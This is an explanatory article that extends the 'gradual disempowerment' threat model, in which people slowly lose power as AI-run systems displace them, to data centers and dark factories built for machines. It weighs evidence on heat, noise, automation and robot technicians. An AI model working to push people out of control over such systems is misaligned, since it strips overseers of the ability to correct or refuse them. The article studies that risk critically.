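# Buildings Made for Machines and Gradual Human Disempowerment

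## How could buildings made for machines weaken human power?

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could slowly lose influence over their economy, culture and governments as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work and decisions that used to depend on them. This could happen without any machine seizing power. AI researchers have mostly discussed the idea in terms of jobs, media and the state. Architects have written about a different change, in which owners lay out data centers (buildings full of computers), warehouses, ports and factories for machines, and few people work there and even fewer visit. If people cannot enter a site, check what goes on in it or refuse it permission, do they also lose some of their power over the society that depends on it?

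### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies and governments mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. They call the fit between a system's results and human wishes "alignment", a word that AI researchers more often apply to a single AI system. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts, such as voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from firms' need for workers and states' need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives both a reason to keep those people educated and reasonably cooperative, whether or not anyone votes for it.

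The implicit kind is easy to overlook because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society without it. They give the example of buying a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, logistics workers and baristas do their jobs, mostly for their own reasons, and because the customer also earns money by doing work that somebody wants. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP (the total value of what the country produces), and labor has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. For governments, the closest thing to a test case is the rentier state, which relies more on oil revenue or similar income than on taxing its citizens. Such a state can act more independently of its citizens, who take less part in politics.

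AI could weaken both kinds of alignment. A firm that can replace strikers with software has less reason to fear a strike, and a household without wages has little spending to withhold in a boycott. A government that taxes AI profits and polices with machines depends less on taxing its citizens' earnings, and it no longer has to worry that its police will refuse an order. None of this requires a hostile AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive these changes, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. They also doubt that one institution would make up for the influence people lose in another. If the state hands out the income that people used to earn, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

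Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and are perhaps richer than before thanks to investments or a basic income, but their share of economic decisions shrinks even as growth figures look healthy. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, and their example is "building vast computing infrastructure" for calculations that no human needs or understands. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities even though the economy is rich. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, pushing up prices, and if machines use a resource more efficiently than people do, markets will tend to move it away from people. The supply chains that keep humans alive could also decay for lack of customers with money.

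A conference version of the argument, *Position* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) brought it to a general audience in October 2026. Criticism of the argument includes *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which identifies uninterrupted AI progress as an assumption that gradual scenarios share.

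The original argument, by Kulveit and colleagues, covers the economy, culture and states, but not buildings. They mention research and law as other areas where similar reasoning might apply. They describe land, electricity and computing infrastructure as things that machines would end up with once people had lost economic power. The claim that the sites themselves help to *cause* that loss, by keeping people out, extends their argument and needs separate support.

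### Dishwashers, data centers and exclusion zones

A data center is a building or campus that houses, powers and cools computers. Korecki and Carissimo (2026), in *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, describe racks of computing units surrounded by cooling, power and network equipment, behind a wall that controls access. Operators usually give a data center's size in megawatts (millions of watts) of electric power.

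The architect Liam Young (2019) reports in *Machine Landscapes* that a typical server cabinet at Facebook used 24,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 2.7 kilowatts. At that rate, one megawatt would have run about 365 cabinets, not counting cooling. Data centers worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, according to an International Energy Agency estimate in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). That is an average of about 47,000 megawatts.

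Designing a building around machines is a form of what the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, calls enveloping, which means reshaping a task's surroundings until a machine of limited ability can do the task. The term comes from robotics, where an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. To automate dishwashing, for example, manufacturers build a waterproof box in which a very simple machine can do the job well, rather than a humanoid robot that stands at the sink.

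Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, explains that enveloping works because it turns difficult tasks into complex ones. He calls tasks difficult if they demand physical skill, which machines handle badly, and complex if they take many steps, which machines handle very well. This also explains why he thought a driverless shuttle was plausible in an airport, which is a controlled place, but a driverless school bus was implausible in his village, where it would have to cope with country roads in snow.

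Enveloping used to be confined to factories and appliances such as dishwashers, but by 2011 Floridi saw it spreading beyond them. He warned that people might have to adjust to surroundings that suit machines because that would be the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work.

Young guest-edited *Machine Landscapes*, an issue of the magazine *Architectural Design*, in which he described server farms, distribution warehouses, unmanned ports and industrial agriculture as "human exclusion zones". Builders once based their units of measurement on the forearm and the thumb, but he argues that machines set the dimensions of these places. On a tour of Facebook's data center in Prineville, Oregon, his party switched off the lights as they left each room because nobody remained inside. Young adds that one engineer there could maintain 25,000 servers a day, though this ratio is now several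 years old and leaves out everyone else on the site.

*Human Exclusion Zones*, Jesse LeCavalier's article in the *Machine Landscapes* issue, describes the area of an automated Amazon warehouse where small robots slide under shelving units and carry them to workers for picking. The robots use their own small lights to read barcodes on the floor, so the company leaves the area dark. Amazon had roughly 30,000 of these robots at the time. LeCavalier draws a political lesson from the warehouse by citing Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology who wrote in 1977 that people faced with systems too large to understand stop taking part and settle for "haphazard monitoring". LeCavalier's example is the shopper who tracks a parcel from checkpoint to checkpoint.

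Young himself is more optimistic. He writes that the sites are "not warning signs" and sees opportunity in places that people can stay away from. A reviewer on the architecture website Archinect also points out that although people cannot live in these buildings, the buildings exist entirely to serve human needs. This makes it harder to cite the architects in support of the disempowerment argument. An automated warehouse may have shed most of its workers, but it still depends on customers and so remains tied to what people want.

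### The argument in four premises

Joined to the account that Kulveit and colleagues give, these observations yield an argument about buildings:

1. Competition favors sites designed for machines.
2. Such sites need fewer people.
3. Fewer people on a site means less access to it, less inspection of it and less local leverage over it.
4. The change is hard to reverse.

If all four hold and enough of the economy moves into such sites, the buildings add to human disempowerment in their own right. Each of the four is a factual claim that evidence could count against.

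Logistics buildings offer some support for premise 1. According to ArchDaily's *Logistics Landscapes*, the movement of robots now determines column spacing and storage layout, with separate zones for robots and controlled paths for workers. The best reason for doubt is Floridi's observation that the more sophisticated a machine is, the less its surroundings have to be adapted to it. A robot that could climb stairs, open doors and handle unfamiliar objects would work in an ordinary building, so a purpose-built one would offer less advantage. Floridi did not expect such robots to be the future, though he was writing in 2019. The premise would be weaker if firms automated old buildings as cheaply as new ones, or if general-purpose robots spread through workplaces that people still use. A site can also suit machines without being hostile to people. Korecki and Carissimo give 18 to 27°C as the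 best temperature range for a data center, which would also suit an office.

Premise 2 depends on what one counts, though it sounds almost self-evident. A site may need very few people per server and still employ many because it is very large. Work can also shift from running machines to repairing, guarding and replacing them. Staffing records could refute the premise if they showed that headcount per unit of output holds steady as sites automate. Less obviously, the premise would also be wrong if the jobs moved to contractors or suppliers who could halt the site as its own staff once could.

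The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which combines three things that can exist without one another. Access is a person's physical and legal ability to enter a site and act there. Inspection is checking by someone other than the operator. Local leverage is what residents and their elected bodies can use to permit a site, refuse it or attach conditions. Employees plausibly help with all three, because they see what happens inside, can talk to an inspector or a reporter, and can stop work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, states the general worry that as central systems exclude people, people have fewer ways to influence those systems.

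Ownership and law may matter far more than the number of people working at a site, though. In 2014 the Irish artist John Gerrard asked to visit several of Google's data centers. Google refused, so Gerrard hired a helicopter and photographed the sites from above, according to *Machine Landscapes*. A company could just as well refuse visitors to a plant with a thousand workers. Premise 3 is weaker if heavily staffed sites turn out to be just as closed to outsiders, if inspectors can enter unstaffed sites just as easily, or if towns keep the power to refuse a site that offers them few jobs. A town might even find it easier to refuse such a site, because it has less to lose. Suppliers can also have leverage over a site without having anyone inside it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) locates control over AI partly with whoever can provide power, cooling and connectivity.

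In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that control is relative, so one group can lose control of a situation while another keeps it. A town that cannot get past a site's gate has lost power to the company that owns the site, but people still hold that power. Kulveit and colleagues worry about humanity as a whole losing power. For closed sites to contribute to that, their owners and national governments would eventually have to lose control too, and the four premises don't show that they would.

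Premise 4 concerns whether anyone could undo the change. The architect Rem Koolhaas, also writing in *Machine Landscapes*, proposed putting a museum inside a data center with almost no change to the building, so that the grid of server racks would also hold art and visitors. He did not know whether it could work. If it did, at modest cost, walls and floor plans would hardly be a permanent barrier. Dependence may be harder to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organizations that keep their legal authority and physical access but still find it hard to intervene, because they have no workable alternative to the system they would switch off. On that view, a formal right to take a task back matters less than whether people could actually do it. Independent fallback systems, human experts who still know the work, and tested transition procedures would help, according to the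 paper. Evidence against premise 4 would be an operator who shuts down a machine-run site, or hands it back to human staff, and keeps the service going.

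## Why do designers take people out of these buildings?

Most of the conditions that make a data center hard on people don't help the computers. Heat wears servers out, and noise is a by-product of cooling them. Operators tolerate both to save money, and they can save more when the building has to suit fewer people.

### Hot air and loud fans

A server turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. In a typical hall, fans draw cool air in at the front of each rack and blow it out at the back into a "hot aisle". The recommended range of 18 to 27°C applies only to the incoming air, and *2011 Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments*, from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, allows up to 45°C for the most tolerant class of equipment. The hot aisle is much hotter, and could reach 60°C when the incoming air is at 40°C. Upsite's *Human Comfort and Safety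 versus Inlet Temperature*, a blog post from a company that sells airflow equipment, estimates 49 to 54°C once the cool side reaches 38°C. Recommendations on heat at work are meant to keep a worker's core temperature below 38°C and call for more rest as conditions get hotter, so a technician could work in such an aisle only in short spells.

Some large operators already run their data centers above the recommended temperature range. ASHRAE's *Operating temperature of data centers* (2025), a letter to a European Commission official, cites reports of 29.4°C at Facebook's data centers and 35°C at Microsoft's in Dublin. The letter keeps 27°C as the recommended maximum and advises against raising it everywhere.

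A hot server room benefits the owner because outside air can replace chillers, the refrigeration machines used in ordinary cooling. But by ASHRAE's figures, servers fail about 1.5 times as often at 30 to 35°C as at a steady 20°C, and they use 7 to 20% more electricity at 35°C than at 15°C. Cheap cooling doesn't have to mean a hot room, however. ASHRAE's engineers calculated from Chicago's 2010 weather that in a data center cooled with outside air, the air entering the servers would exceed 30°C for only 4.6% of the year, or about 400 hours. Over the whole year, the servers would fail about as often as at a steady 20°C, and people could work comfortably on the cool side of the racks for most of that time.

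Warmer air also makes the room louder, because the fans have to spin faster. Their sound power rises with roughly the fifth power of their speed, so spinning 20% faster adds about 4 decibels (dB). ASHRAE predicted how loud an aisle of high-end servers would get at higher temperatures, starting from 85 decibels weighted for human hearing, or dB(A), at 25°C.

Alnuaimy, Shushura and Zhyrov (2022), in *Impact of Noise Inside Server Room*, list two American limits that help to interpret those predictions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, allows 90 dB(A) for eight hours and halves the time for every 5 dB above that. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which only makes recommendations, starts from 85 dB(A) and halves the time for every 3 dB. Together with ASHRAE's predictions, the two rules give these daily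 limits for someone standing in the aisle without ear protection:

| Air entering the servers | Predicted noise | OSHA limit | NIOSH limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 85.0 dB(A) | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 30°C | 89.7 dB(A) | 8.3 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 35°C | 91.4 dB(A) | 6.6 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 40°C | 93.4 dB(A) | 5.0 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 45°C | 97.9 dB(A) | 2.7 hours | 24 minutes |

Noise varies a lot between actual rooms. Alnuaimy and colleagues recorded at most 82.7 dB(A) in a small room with two racks, which would satisfy both limits. Scampton (2026), in *Noise risk management*, puts a full data hall at 80 to 90 dB(A) and new AI systems at up to 110 dB, although Scampton's consultancy has not yet seen a huge increase among its British customers. British noise rules take effect at 80 dB over an eight-hour day, and at 110 dB a worker would reach that threshold in less than a minute.

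NVIDIA's *Sound Mitigation* rates a single DGX H100, a server built for AI, at 98.7 dB and warns that 106 dB is possible. These figures measure sound power, the total sound a machine gives off, so the level at a person's ear would differ. The 98.7 dB rating is about 30 times the sound power ASHRAE assumed for an entire rack.

Ear protection lets technicians stay longer, but it also makes it hard for them to talk to each other, which they most need to do when something has gone wrong. Alnuaimy and colleagues say headsets that solve this problem cost over $1,000 each.

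### Dense racks, liquid and robots

The Facebook cabinets that Young described used an average of 2.7 kilowatts each. *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements*, a study guide for a technical exam, gives about 120 kilowatts for one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, as much as 44 of those cabinets. Packing chips together shortens the connections between them, but air can't easily carry away so much heat, so operators pipe liquid to the chips instead. Liquid cooling could make the room more pleasant for people because it replaces many noisy fans.

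Immersion cooling changes the technician's job more, because the whole server sits in liquid and a person can no longer fix it by sliding it out of a rack. Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center?* describes a system that the startup TMGcore demonstrated in 2019. Its servers sit in a tank of fluid that boils as the chips heat it, and the vapor carries the heat away. When a server fails, a robotic arm lifts it out, puts it in an enclosure beside the tank and plugs in a spare.

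Robots work best at repeated tasks in surroundings that don't change, and people walking around disrupt those surroundings. This helps explain the dark floor set aside for robots in the Amazon warehouse that LeCavalier described. A person could presumably cross the floor if the robots stopped, so people stay off it to keep the robots moving, not because the place itself would harm them. Facebook's data center in North Carolina was less restrictive in 2015. Robotic arms fetched discs of old photos from inside storage racks in a mostly dark hall, but a visiting journalist could still walk past them.

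Data Center Frontier expected robots to take over server repairs first at companies that own a whole site and everything in it, because they can standardize every rack. A data center that rents space to many customers has to accept whatever equipment they bring. The article also pointed out that an operator with few or no staff can let a site run hotter and more humid. That heat can drive out more people, which lets the operator raise the temperature again.

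### Project Natick

Microsoft excluded people almost completely by putting a data center on the seabed. Project Natick grew out of a 2013 paper by an employee who had served on a US Navy submarine. After a 105-day trial in the Pacific in 2015, the company sealed 12 racks of servers in a steel cylinder 12.2 meters long and filled it with dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure. In June 2018 it lowered the capsule 36 meters (117 feet) to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. The capsule contained no oxygen, so even on dry land nobody could have worked inside without breathing equipment. Lowering it and bringing it back up each took a full day and unusually calm seas.

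The capsule ran untouched for 25 months. *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, an article in the trade publication DCD, reports that 6 of its 855 servers failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a control group in an ordinary data center on land. (Microsoft gives the number of servers under water as 864.) The failure rate was 0.7% under water and 5.9% on land, so the underwater rate was roughly one-eighth of the rate on land.

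Luck is an unlikely explanation. If location had made no difference and servers failed independently, the chance of 8 or more of the 14 failures occurring in the small land group would have been less than 1 in 5,000. The failure rate on land works out to 2.8% a year, within the range of 2.5 to 3.8% that ASHRAE cites for two data centers that supplied their servers with air at about 20°C, so the servers on land were not unusually fragile.

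The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Microsoft's team suspected that the main causes were the nitrogen in the capsule, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and the absence of people who might bump the equipment. According to DCD, the company also pointed to the steady temperature of the sea. The experiment changed all three at once, so isolating the effect of people would have required another group of servers, for example in a sealed capsule full of ordinary air. Microsoft announced in a 2020 article that the trial had confirmed the team's hypothesis, but in the same article project researcher Spencer Fowers said, "We have to figure out what exactly gives us this benefit."

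Whatever the cause, so few servers failed that repairs hardly mattered. The plan was to leave failed servers switched off and replace all the servers about every five years. If failures had continued at the same rate, the capsule would have lost less than 2% of its servers in that time. An operator who can tolerate that loss has little reason to design a room that a technician can enter.

Microsoft gave up on undersea data centers, although Noelle Walsh, who headed its data center division, said the project had worked. "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world," she told DCD. Windows Central's *Microsoft waves goodbye to underwater data centers* (2024) notes that the company gave few details about its reasons. eeNews Europe's *Microsoft cans subsea datacentre project* reports that Microsoft's research had shifted toward generative AI.

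Size may have been part of the problem. The capsule used 240 kilowatts, which would power just two of the GB300 racks, and a one-gigawatt AI campus would need more than 4,000 such capsules. The equipment also goes out of date quickly. The architect Marina Otero Verzier puts its useful life at three or perhaps four years in *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, a 2026 conversation with the AI researcher Kate Crawford in Harvard Design Magazine. A capsule should stay shut for five. Microsoft did not offer either explanation, though, and the Chinese company Highlander has since put a commercial data center under the sea.

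DCD also asked Walsh whether Natick pointed to data centers run by robots without people. Walsh said Microsoft was interested in robots mostly because some new servers will be very heavy, and added that "we need people". So Microsoft, the company that tested a sealed data center most thoroughly, did not conclude that all its buildings should work that way.

### What workplace law requires when nobody is there

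Safety law protects workers, so its requirements for a room depend on who works there. Above 85 dB(A), according to ASHRAE, employers must run hearing conservation programs. These generally involve hearing tests, noise monitoring, warning signs and training, and can be quite costly. Above 87 dB(A) in Europe or 90 dB(A) in the United States, employers must also require ear protection, rotate staff or make the equipment quieter. All these duties depend on the noise that employees are exposed to, so they don't apply to a 98 dB(A) hall with nobody in it.

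An operator can therefore comply either by making the machines quieter or by keeping people away from them. Alnuaimy and colleagues explain that OSHA recommends changing equipment rather than schedules, but reducing the time staff spend in the room is also a recognized method, and it may well be cheaper than replacing the fans.

Safety rules on heat leave operators still more freedom. Upsite found no OSHA standard that requires specific responses to specific temperatures, though the "general duty clause" of US safety law requires employers to protect employees from recognized serious hazards. Again, an operator with no employees in the hot aisle has to do little to comply until a technician needs to go in for a repair.

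Rules meant to protect workers can thus give an owner another reason to have fewer of them on site. Rules about the machines themselves avoid some of this problem. Scampton points out that British regulations require manufacturers to take account of noise risks when they supply machinery, so the company that designs the server shares the burden with the one that sends someone to repair it.

### How much of the exclusion is a choice?

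The architect Rem Koolhaas sees little human choice in the design of these buildings. New Left Review's *Alien Future* quotes him describing a Nevada industrial park as "based strictly on codes, algorithms, technologies, engineering, not intention". The essay adds that no one works in data centers, which is hard to reconcile with Walsh's remark about needing people. Koolhaas's description fits a capsule full of nitrogen fairly well, but it fits most data centers badly, because an owner who lets the air reach 35°C has chosen to accept worse working conditions and more failed servers in return for a smaller cooling bill.

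Keeping a hall fit for people mostly takes energy and space. The owner can hold the air at 27°C or below and pay for any cooling the local climate doesn't provide. IBM's *Acoustics* recommends placing noisy machines farther apart, which lowers the noise but takes up floor space. Data Center Frontier expected that people would still need platforms or gangways to reach equipment if robots allowed operators to stack it higher. Alnuaimy and colleagues suggest choosing the distance between racks so that some of the noise cancels out, but they tested this with two loudspeakers, and a hall with thousands of fans would be far less predictable.

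The extra building work need not add much to the total cost. Otero puts land and buildings at 15% of the cost of a data center, computing equipment at 60%, and power generation at 25%. If wider aisles and better access raised the cost of land and buildings by a fifth, the whole project would cost 3% more. Delay could be a bigger obstacle. Crawford describes companies that put data centers in tents because they cannot put up buildings fast enough, and such companies are unlikely to wait for gangways to be built.

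Owners also restrict entry for security, which has much less to do with engineering, so making the halls quieter or cooler would not remove the restrictions. They have ordinary reasons, such as protecting expensive hardware and their customers' data. But Crawford, who spent five years on fieldwork for a book about AI, says in Harvard Design Magazine that data centers are rapidly closing to researchers who used to go inside and talk to people, because they are increasingly treated as high-security sites.

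Security rules also affect different people than heat and noise do. Heat and noise matter most to technicians, who may have to spend hours in a hall every day. An inspector or a reporter needs far less time. Even in the loudest case in the table above, the stricter limit would allow 24 minutes without earplugs, which is enough for a first look at the hall. But a guard at the gate can turn that visitor away and let the technician in, unless the law gives the visitor a right to enter. The physical design of these buildings therefore mainly threatens the jobs inside them, while outside scrutiny depends much more on the owner's rules about who may enter.

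## How empty are automated factories and data centers today?

Companies call a site "lights-out" if it runs without people, but they disagree about how long the people have to be gone. According to TechTarget's *The road to automation*, some data center managers reserve the term for a building that never needs anyone, while others apply it to one that runs by itself overnight or at weekends. A rough scale keeps these cases apart:

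1. Unattended at night: staff work by day and leave the machines running when they go home.
2. Run remotely: operators watch the site from somewhere else, and people visit to service it.
3. Repaired by robots: machines do the repairs as well, under human supervision.
4. Never entered: nobody goes inside from the day the site starts up until the day it shuts down.

Microsoft's undersea capsule, which ran for 25 months, is the clearest example of a site that nobody entered. Factories have run unattended at night since at least 1981, and the internet company AOL opened a remotely run data center in 2011. Meta, Facebook's parent company, is now testing robot repairs at sites that still rely on human technicians. Many sites don't fit a single level, because their machines do some jobs alone but need people for others.

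### Factories that run through the night

Papers Past's *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a 1981 newspaper report, describes a plant where the Japanese company Yamazaki made machine tools and lathes. By the company's account, six people worked the first shift and six the second. The plant then ran for eight hours from midnight with nobody on the premises, so it had "no workers" for only a third of the day. The company's marketing manager said a conventional factory would need 250 workers on every shift, or 750 people a day instead of 12. Yamazaki was also offering to build such factories for foreign buyers at about $20 million each, so the manager had good reason to make the contrast look dramatic.

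A machine can run alone only while it has material to work on and somewhere to put the finished parts. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, addressed this by connecting its machine tools to automatic warehouses and using robots to load and unload them. *Direct input and output system*, an article based on an interview with the engineer Tetsuro Mori, describes the material-handling system he created and its place in FANUC's plan for 720 hours (30 days) of unattended manufacturing. FANUC seems to have come close to this. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* cites a CNN Money report that by 2003 the company's factory near Mount Fuji ran unsupervised for up to a month, while robots built about 50 other robots a day.

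FANUC now describes its factories more modestly. Its *Introduction of Factories* says that the machining shops can run unmanned for "long hours, including nights and weekends". A weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning lasts about 60 hours, a twelfth of the 720. Elsewhere in the same group of factories, robots assemble some units, such as tool changers, by themselves. But people assemble spindles and heavy machine parts with collaborative robots, which are designed to work safely next to them.

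Progress toward full automation has also been slow. FANUC first attempted it in 2000, in a building where robots cut, bend, weld and paint sheet metal to make cabinets. Parts moved through the building inefficiently, and small stoppages interrupted the work. The company added a second building in 2011 and a third in 2016, each with improvements, and began renewing the first in 2022. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* gives the current goal as running compact equipment "for long hours with minimal staff", so the company was still planning for some staff.

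A newer FANUC factory is evidence against the idea that automation makes buildings hostile to people, because the project that automated most of the work also improved conditions for the remaining workers. In June 2024 the company moved the machining of its motor parts into a single plant, where machines handle everything from the supply of materials to shipping. They even replace the jaws that grip each part on the lathe. FANUC's old machining factories were harsh and full of mist from cutting fluid. *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* explains that in the new plant FANUC put the machines that produce mist beneath the exhaust system and improved the ventilation until the air was as safe as in an ordinary assembly factory.

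### Xiaomi's dark factory

The best-known recent "dark factory", or lights-out factory, is the one the Chinese smartphone maker Xiaomi opened in Beijing's Changping district in 2024. Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, reports that the factory cost $343 million, runs 11 production lines around the clock and can make more than 10 million phones a year.

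Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said in a video quoted by New Atlas that "100% of the key processes are automated", but the quote doesn't specify which processes count as key. The company's figure for the whole production line is 81%, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. Xiaomi's *2020 Annual Report* gave about 63% for an earlier smart factory. If the company measured both the same way, the unautomated share fell by about half in a few years, from about 37% to 19%.

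Duc describes people loading components into the machines that build circuit boards, and moving assembled phones to the packaging equipment. SlashGear also mentions people doing supervision and maintenance. FANUC gave similar loading and unloading jobs to its automatic warehouses, so Xiaomi could presumably automate them too if it thought the cost worthwhile. Maintenance is probably harder to automate because breakdowns vary more. According to VnExpress, the engineering company Siemens defines a dark factory as one that requires no people on site, and for now Xiaomi's factory does not meet that definition.

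Xiaomi's marketing also exaggerated the speed of the lines. The company claimed one phone per second, or more than 31 million a year. SlashGear corrects this to one every 3.15 seconds, the rate implied by 10 million a year. The automation percentages are hard to interpret because the remaining 19% of a process could require 50 people or 1,000.

Xiaomi's plant is unusual among automated factories because phones are fiddly to make. Automation has generally gone furthest in more standardized work, such as making computer chips and batteries. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) cites research by the consultancy Deloitte that puts annual sales of industrial robots at roughly 500,000, about the same as in 2021. Sales would probably be climbing if factories everywhere were emptying quickly, so the figures suggest that automation has so far been steady rather than rapid. Flat sales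 still add robots each year, although some replace old ones, and Deloitte expects annual sales to double by 2030.

### Twenty years of lights-out data centers

In 2006 HP planned to replace its 85 data centers with six. Its chief information officer, Randall Mott, promised that all six would be lights-out. In Computerwoche's *Premier 100*, Mott said this meant that only security staff would work inside, while people could run the computers from "anywhere in the world". HP chose sites in Atlanta, Houston and Austin, and eWeek's *HP to Consolidate Global Data Centers* reports that its administrators were to manage the centers remotely with HP's own software.

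Mott expected to move administrators and to need fewer of them. HP described one administrator for every 20 servers as typical, and Mott thought each administrator would handle more than 200 in the new centers. At that ratio, the company would need fewer than a tenth as many administrators for the same number of machines. Those who remained would no longer have to live near Atlanta, Houston or Austin.

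HP still used security guards, but in 2011 AOL opened a data center with no full-time staff, not even guards. *AOL Launches New 'Lights Out' Data Center* (Miller, 2011) quotes Mike Manos, who ran the company's technology operations, as saying that the site had "absolutely no employees stationed at the facility full time, contract, or otherwise".

In an ordinary data center, a technician may have to rush to fix a failed server. AOL could do without on-site staff because its software moved the affected work to another data center, and outside vendors repaired the broken equipment later, on a scheduled visit. The company first tried this method for three months in data centers that still had staff. Manos said it was "hugely cost beneficial" because AOL no longer had to pay people to wait for something to go wrong.

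The method depends on having somewhere else to move the work, though. AOL could leave one building empty partly because it had others, and it had tested its software in larger ones. It was also building in small units of 500 kilowatts to 1 megawatt, although Manos didn't give the size or location of the empty site. A one-gigawatt AI campus would equal at least a thousand such units. An operator with that much of its capacity in one place may find it much harder to move the work elsewhere and wait for a repair visit.

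Other operators had also tried unmanned sites, and some later put people back. Doug Adams, chief executive of NTT Global Data Centers, said in Monsanto's *Some cloud experts say lights-out data centers are a bright idea* that unmanned facilities had once been the norm. As the systems grew larger and more complex, he said, operators came to see leaving them unattended around the clock as potentially "very dangerous". He was not sure that full automation would ever arrive. Ed LaFrance of Datacate, a data center company in Sacramento, saw the appeal of unmanned sites because labor is often one of an operator's largest costs, but he said that many data centers still have people working day and night.

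Some of the resistance comes from outside the industry. According to TechTarget, company boards and insurers are unlikely to be comfortable with a site where an automated system could trigger a shutdown with nobody present to confirm the decision. If insurers insist on having someone on site, people could remain in a building long after the engineers stop needing them.

### The people outside the photograph

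Data centers need more people than pictures of them suggest, as Taylor (2019) explains in *The Data Center as Technological Wilderness*. Taylor, an anthropologist, spent 15 months between 2015 and 2017 visiting data centers and interviewing people who worked in the industry. The facilities in the study had people on site 24 hours a day, every day of the year, but the industry's photographs showed empty corridors and neon light.

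A photographer told Taylor that most data centers ask for pictures without their workers, because an employee in jeans fixing a server "ruins the vibe". During shoots, the photographer had to keep asking technicians and engineers to step out of the frame. The head of a cloud company said that clients worry about human error, which the industry blames for most failures, so a building looks safer if it appears to have no humans in it. Google was an exception and often showed its technicians to look friendly and open.

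Taylor lists people the photographs leave out, including cleaners, security guards, maintenance workers, sales staff and disaster recovery officers. Many data centers have showers, and a few have beds. One London operator installed sleeping pods so that its staff could stay on site during the 2012 Olympics. Taylor acknowledges that a growing number of data centers were "dark", but found that these too needed regular visits from people to keep running.

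Several of Taylor's interviewees seemed almost embarrassed that people were still at work, and treated their presence as evidence that automation was behind schedule. One executive was disappointed to find Amazon's warehouses "old-school" because they relied on workers. The executive predicted about a decade ago, roughly ten years after HP's announcement, that it was "only a matter of time" before unmanned data centers became normal.

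Taylor does not claim that the fieldwork represents the whole industry, and operators who let an anthropologist in may differ from those who don't. A data center can also feel deserted with people on site around the clock. At the Facebook data center that Young toured, each engineer could look after so many servers that most rooms would be empty most of the time even with a full shift at work. Young's account of dark rooms and Taylor's account of busy buildings could therefore have been describing the same kind of place.

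### Robots on patrol and robots with hands

Data center robots are better at inspection than at manual work. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) reports that they can already patrol a hall, measure its temperature row by row and spot leaks fairly reliably. Plugging in cables and swapping server parts remain difficult. A robot has to distinguish the cables in a tangle and handle one without disturbing the others, and a small mistake can cause an outage. The article, from January 2026, predicts that patrol robots will spread over the next one to two years and that robots capable of basic manual work will follow in two to four.

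Boston Dynamics already sells a four-legged patrol robot called Spot for $175,000 to $300,000, and Angelo quotes one of the company's managers describing "a huge, huge uptick in interest" from data centers. Spot walks the site, films it, alerts people to intruders and can look for puddles, but people still have to respond to the alerts and mop up the puddles. The company estimates that a robot pays for itself within two years. It would have to save its owner at least $87,500 to $150,000 a year to do so, which suggests roughly how much companies spend on human patrols.

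Robots that repair computers are still on trial. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) notes that Google announced in 2024 that it was testing robots for data center management. Much more is known about Meta's trials, thanks to WIRED's interviews with current and former workers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes them:

| Supplier | What the robot does | Where |
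|---|---|---|
| Watney Robotics | Two robots, each with two arms, swap network cables | Altoona, Iowa |
| Kinova | A robotic arm turns servers off and on | Not stated |
| ABB | Machines take out components and push them back in | Prometheus data center, New Albany, Ohio |

The Watney robots have been working since June 2025. After more than a year, they were still slower than human technicians, and people still supervised them. Meta also has a much simpler device that only presses the power button on a small computer such as a Mac Mini. Older robots that move heavy server racks and keep track of equipment are past the trial stage. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that some are in use in Iowa and Virginia.

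Even the older robots need a lot of help. The inventory robots can have trouble at corners and around cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complain about how much time the robots spend recharging and have to move some of them between buildings by hand. Helen Oleynikova, the chief executive of Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

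Meta has also acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the intensive cabling of Nvidia's dense GB300 racks. For now, the densest racks may need more manual work than ordinary ones.

One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping system could eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles. "It's coming for us all, unfortunately," the worker said. TechRadar exaggerated this estimate, warning that robots could replace 80% of human roles. The original figure is one employee's guess, though an employee who does the work may be well placed to make it.

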